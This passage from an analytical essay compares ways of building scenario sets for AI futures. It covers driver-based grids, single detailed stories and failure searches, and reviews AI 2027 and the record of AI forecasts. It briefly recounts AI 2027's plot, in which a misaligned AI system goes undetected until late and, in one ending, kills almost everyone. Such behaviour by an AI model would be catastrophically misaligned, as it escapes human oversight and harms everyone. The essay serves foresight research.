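None of these experiments compares a scenario set built from drivers with one built from outcomes. They usually compare people who have scenarios with people who don't. For example, in *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design*, Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso had engineers and students weigh the environmental and financial sides of a new technology with and without scenarios. Chermack and colleagues still leave comparisons of methods that combine scenarios with other decision tools to future research. The crisis-planning pilot by Mengesha and colleagues came closer. It found as much variation within threat labels as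 between them, but it tested capabilities rather than people's decisions.

Researchers could feasibly test whether organising scenarios by drivers improves decisions by writing a game in which hidden settings fix how hard alignment is and how fast AI research goes. Each player would read one of two scenario sets containing the same facts, one organised by drivers and the other by outcomes, and then divide a budget among several plans. If 50% of one group and 65% of the other would pick the best plan, the researchers would need about 170 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

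Studies that compare construction methods have mostly examined the scenarios themselves. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published four storylines, arranged by whether the world becomes more global or more regional and whether it prioritizes economic growth or the environment. Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler checked them in 2012 using cross-impact balance analysis, which scores how strongly each development promotes or hinders the others. They found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive development.

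This shows that a respected team working largely by intuition can leave out an important kind of future, and that a systematic check can find it. The check also depends on judgement, since someone has to supply the scores. It doesn't show whether governments with the fuller set would have chosen better climate policies. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenarios counter bias as mixed. They didn't check the sets from their program against anyone's decisions either, only against later events.

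A systematic method doesn't remove the biases of the people using it. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates, in which first showing participants a real but one-sided view of the business environment could dramatically change the scenarios they then developed. A team that has just read about an AI breakthrough may therefore choose different axes, or rule out different pairs of values, than a team that has just read about a failed product.

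Two cases in the special issue suggest that structure may matter less than whether anyone acts on the scenarios. A study of public reports from 24 large Australian companies found that many treated climate scenarios as a disclosure exercise. Only some showed a definite change in their investments, business models or risk management.

The other case is NASA's Johnson Space Center. Around 2005 a planning team wrote three futures for the centre, in which it emphasised programme management, excellent operations or partnerships with companies and other countries. The centre could partly choose among these roles, so they would make poor columns in a decision table. The centre's leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, rejected the scenarios in 2006 and wrote their own. Yet the idea of partnerships survived, and the centre later formed alliances and created a post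 of chief technologist. This suggests that a poorly structured set can still be useful, but the account comes partly from an insider, and the growth of commercial spaceflight might have led to the same changes without any scenarios.

### The case for a single detailed story

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario of recent years, follows little of the advice about building scenario sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published it in April 2025 through a group now called the AI Futures Project. The scenario tells a single story, with dates, about a fictional American company that automates its own research during a race with China. Late in 2027 the company finds evidence that its best system is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds safer systems,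 which leave a small group of people with enormous power.

AI 2027 compares its task to predicting a third world war and admits that this is in a sense impossible. Its authors thought it worthwhile because writing out the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Concrete predictions also let other people state exactly where they disagree, and let everyone check later who was right. The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

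This is a strong case. The writer of a dated story has to choose an order of events, which the yes-or-no answers in the Centre for Future Generations' set left open, and explain how the people involved come to make their mistakes. Critics can also raise very specific objections, which they could hardly do with a scenario called "fast progress". In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, criticised a curve behind the forecast in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take 10T months (T + 0.9T + 0.81T + …), so the curve reaches infinity by then wherever it starts. The forecasters replied in detail and later replaced the model.

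The main objection is that adding detail to a story cannot raise the chance that all of it comes true, and usually lowers it. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of following from the previous ones, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Yet people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, so the second group gave a higher probability, even though its event was a special case of the first.

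Schoemaker regards this error as useful because, he argues, scenarios use one bias to counteract another. A manager who is too sure that oil will stay cheap may take a shortage seriously only after reading a vivid account of how it could happen. The argument depends on having several stories, so that each makes the others seem less certain. With only one, nothing offsets the extra plausibility that a vivid account creates. The port experts' behaviour after a morning with one scenario suggests that the effect extends to investment advice. *Scenario Planning and Foresight* makes the general point that foresight tools can improve how managers think but can also narrow what they expect.

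*AI 2027* was never meant as a prediction that its whole story would come true. At publication, 2027 was the most likely single year in the underlying estimates, and the median dates were later. But newspapers treated a later change in those estimates as the postponement of a prediction, as readers tend to do with a single scenario.

The second ending only helps readers examine the company's decision, because both endings start from the same events and keep the drivers the same. They do not vary alignment difficulty. The authors say the slower ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, so neither ending shows a slowdown that fails because alignment is too hard. Neither ending shows AI progress levelling off, either. A funder choosing between a pause and new alignment methods would have to write those scenarios separately.

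### How *AI 2027* has fared

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025. Measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the predictions without numbers were on track. At that pace, the story's 32 months from publication to superintelligence would become about 49, and superintelligence would arrive in 2029. By early 2026, the authors had also moved their own forecasts later.

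The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

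The story's pace therefore looks much better at the end of 2026 than it did at the beginning. But its most important claims concern events that have not happened yet, so this does not show that the structure works. Even a correct date would not confirm that races cause companies to ignore warnings, or that current training methods produce misaligned systems. A foundation that had tied its grants to the authors' expected dates would have changed course twice in less than two years, whereas one that had used pace as a driver could have kept its scenarios and reweighted them.

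### When the whole range is too slow

Scenario writers choose the range of each driver, and they can get it wrong in the same way forecasters do. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues complained that AI forecasting had no resolved forecasts to show how reliable its methods were. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd began to supply some by scoring 18 months of predictions.

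Superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record on other questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

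Scenario sets show some of the same error. AI's ability in mathematics passed the lowest capability level in the British government's 2026 set within months. Three of the four scenarios by Kilian and colleagues in 2022 put advanced AI after 2042. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, at least for its first year. Todd's results suggest taking the slow end of the range from superforecasters and the fast end from company leaders. That range would have contained what happened over the 18 months he studied. But this was one short period of rapid progress, and during a slump the slow end might need to be even slower.

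Separating the drivers well cannot make up for testing a range of values that excludes what actually happens. Suppose a foundation is considering a three-year study of whether current alignment methods will keep working. AI outgrows those methods in eight years in its slow scenarios and in four years in its fast ones. The foundation combines each timeline with easy and hard alignment, which gives four scenarios. The study finishes in time in all of them, so it looks like a robust choice. But if AI outgrows the methods in 18 months, the study will finish too late, and the advice will be wrong in all four scenarios.

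The foundation can protect itself by working out what would make its plan fail before choosing a range. It doesn't need a forecast to see that a three-year study fails if AI outgrows current methods in less than three years. It can then ask whether that timing is plausible. Assumption-based planning and scenario discovery both start from failures in this way.

Defining drivers separately also makes a bad range easier to correct. If pace has its own definition, the foundation can change "four years" to "18 months" and reassess each plan in the fast scenarios. In a single story, pace affects what every character knows and does, so changing it means rewriting most of the text. In a list of outcomes, pace may not appear at all, in which case nobody would know what to correct.

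Sarma and colleagues would lean towards the harder scenarios in any range, because tools developed for them often work well in easier ones too. That is true of skills such as testing models quickly, but preparing for the worst still has a downside if research turns out to be slow and alignment easy.

### Comparing the structures

In the table, "measured" means someone checked or counted the feature in an actual scenario set or list. "Argued" means it follows from how the structure works or from someone's reasoning, and "untested" means there is only a rough judgement. Even the measured entries describe the scenarios, not the quality of the decisions people made with them. The last column shows whether a reader could tell the effect of alignment difficulty from the effect of the pace of AI research.

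| Structure | Overlap | Causal explanation | Coverage | Cost | Separates difficulty from pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks or outcomes | Often high; it blurred a survey of AI researchers (measured) | Weak, since causes and results sit side by side (argued) | Patchy; AI risk lists average 8 of 24 subdomains (measured) | Low (untested) | No (argued) |
| Two-by-two grid | None between cells with clear definitions (argued) | Good within each story (argued) | Narrow; the climate storylines neglected carbon-intensive futures (measured) | Moderate (untested) | Yes, if these are the axes and other drivers stay constant (argued) |
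| Morphological analysis | None between configurations (argued) | Weak, mostly hidden in the judgements about pairs (argued) | Wide, but Norway's first set did not fit Crimea (measured) | 176 judgements for Norway's four variables (measured) | Only if the final selection keeps them apart (argued) |
| Cross-impact balance analysis | None between configurations (argued) | Good for direct influences, including loops (argued) | Favours stable futures and can miss transitions (argued) | Twice as many judgements as a consistency check (argued) | Not reliably, since stable futures may differ in several drivers (argued) |
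| Balanced set of driver combinations | None (argued) | Depends on the stories added later (argued) | Every pair of values, but not every set of three (argued) | Four stories for three drivers (untested) | Yes, if the effects are additive (argued) |
| Search for a plan's failures | Possible (argued) | Shows the conditions for failure, but not always the reason (argued) | One box held 51% of failures in a software example (measured) | Low by hand, high with a detailed model (untested) | Only if the analyst varies both (argued) |
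| Single detailed story | Does not arise with one story (argued) | Strong, including the order of events (argued) | One path, or two with a second ending (argued) | High; *AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises and 100 reviewers (measured) | No (argued) |
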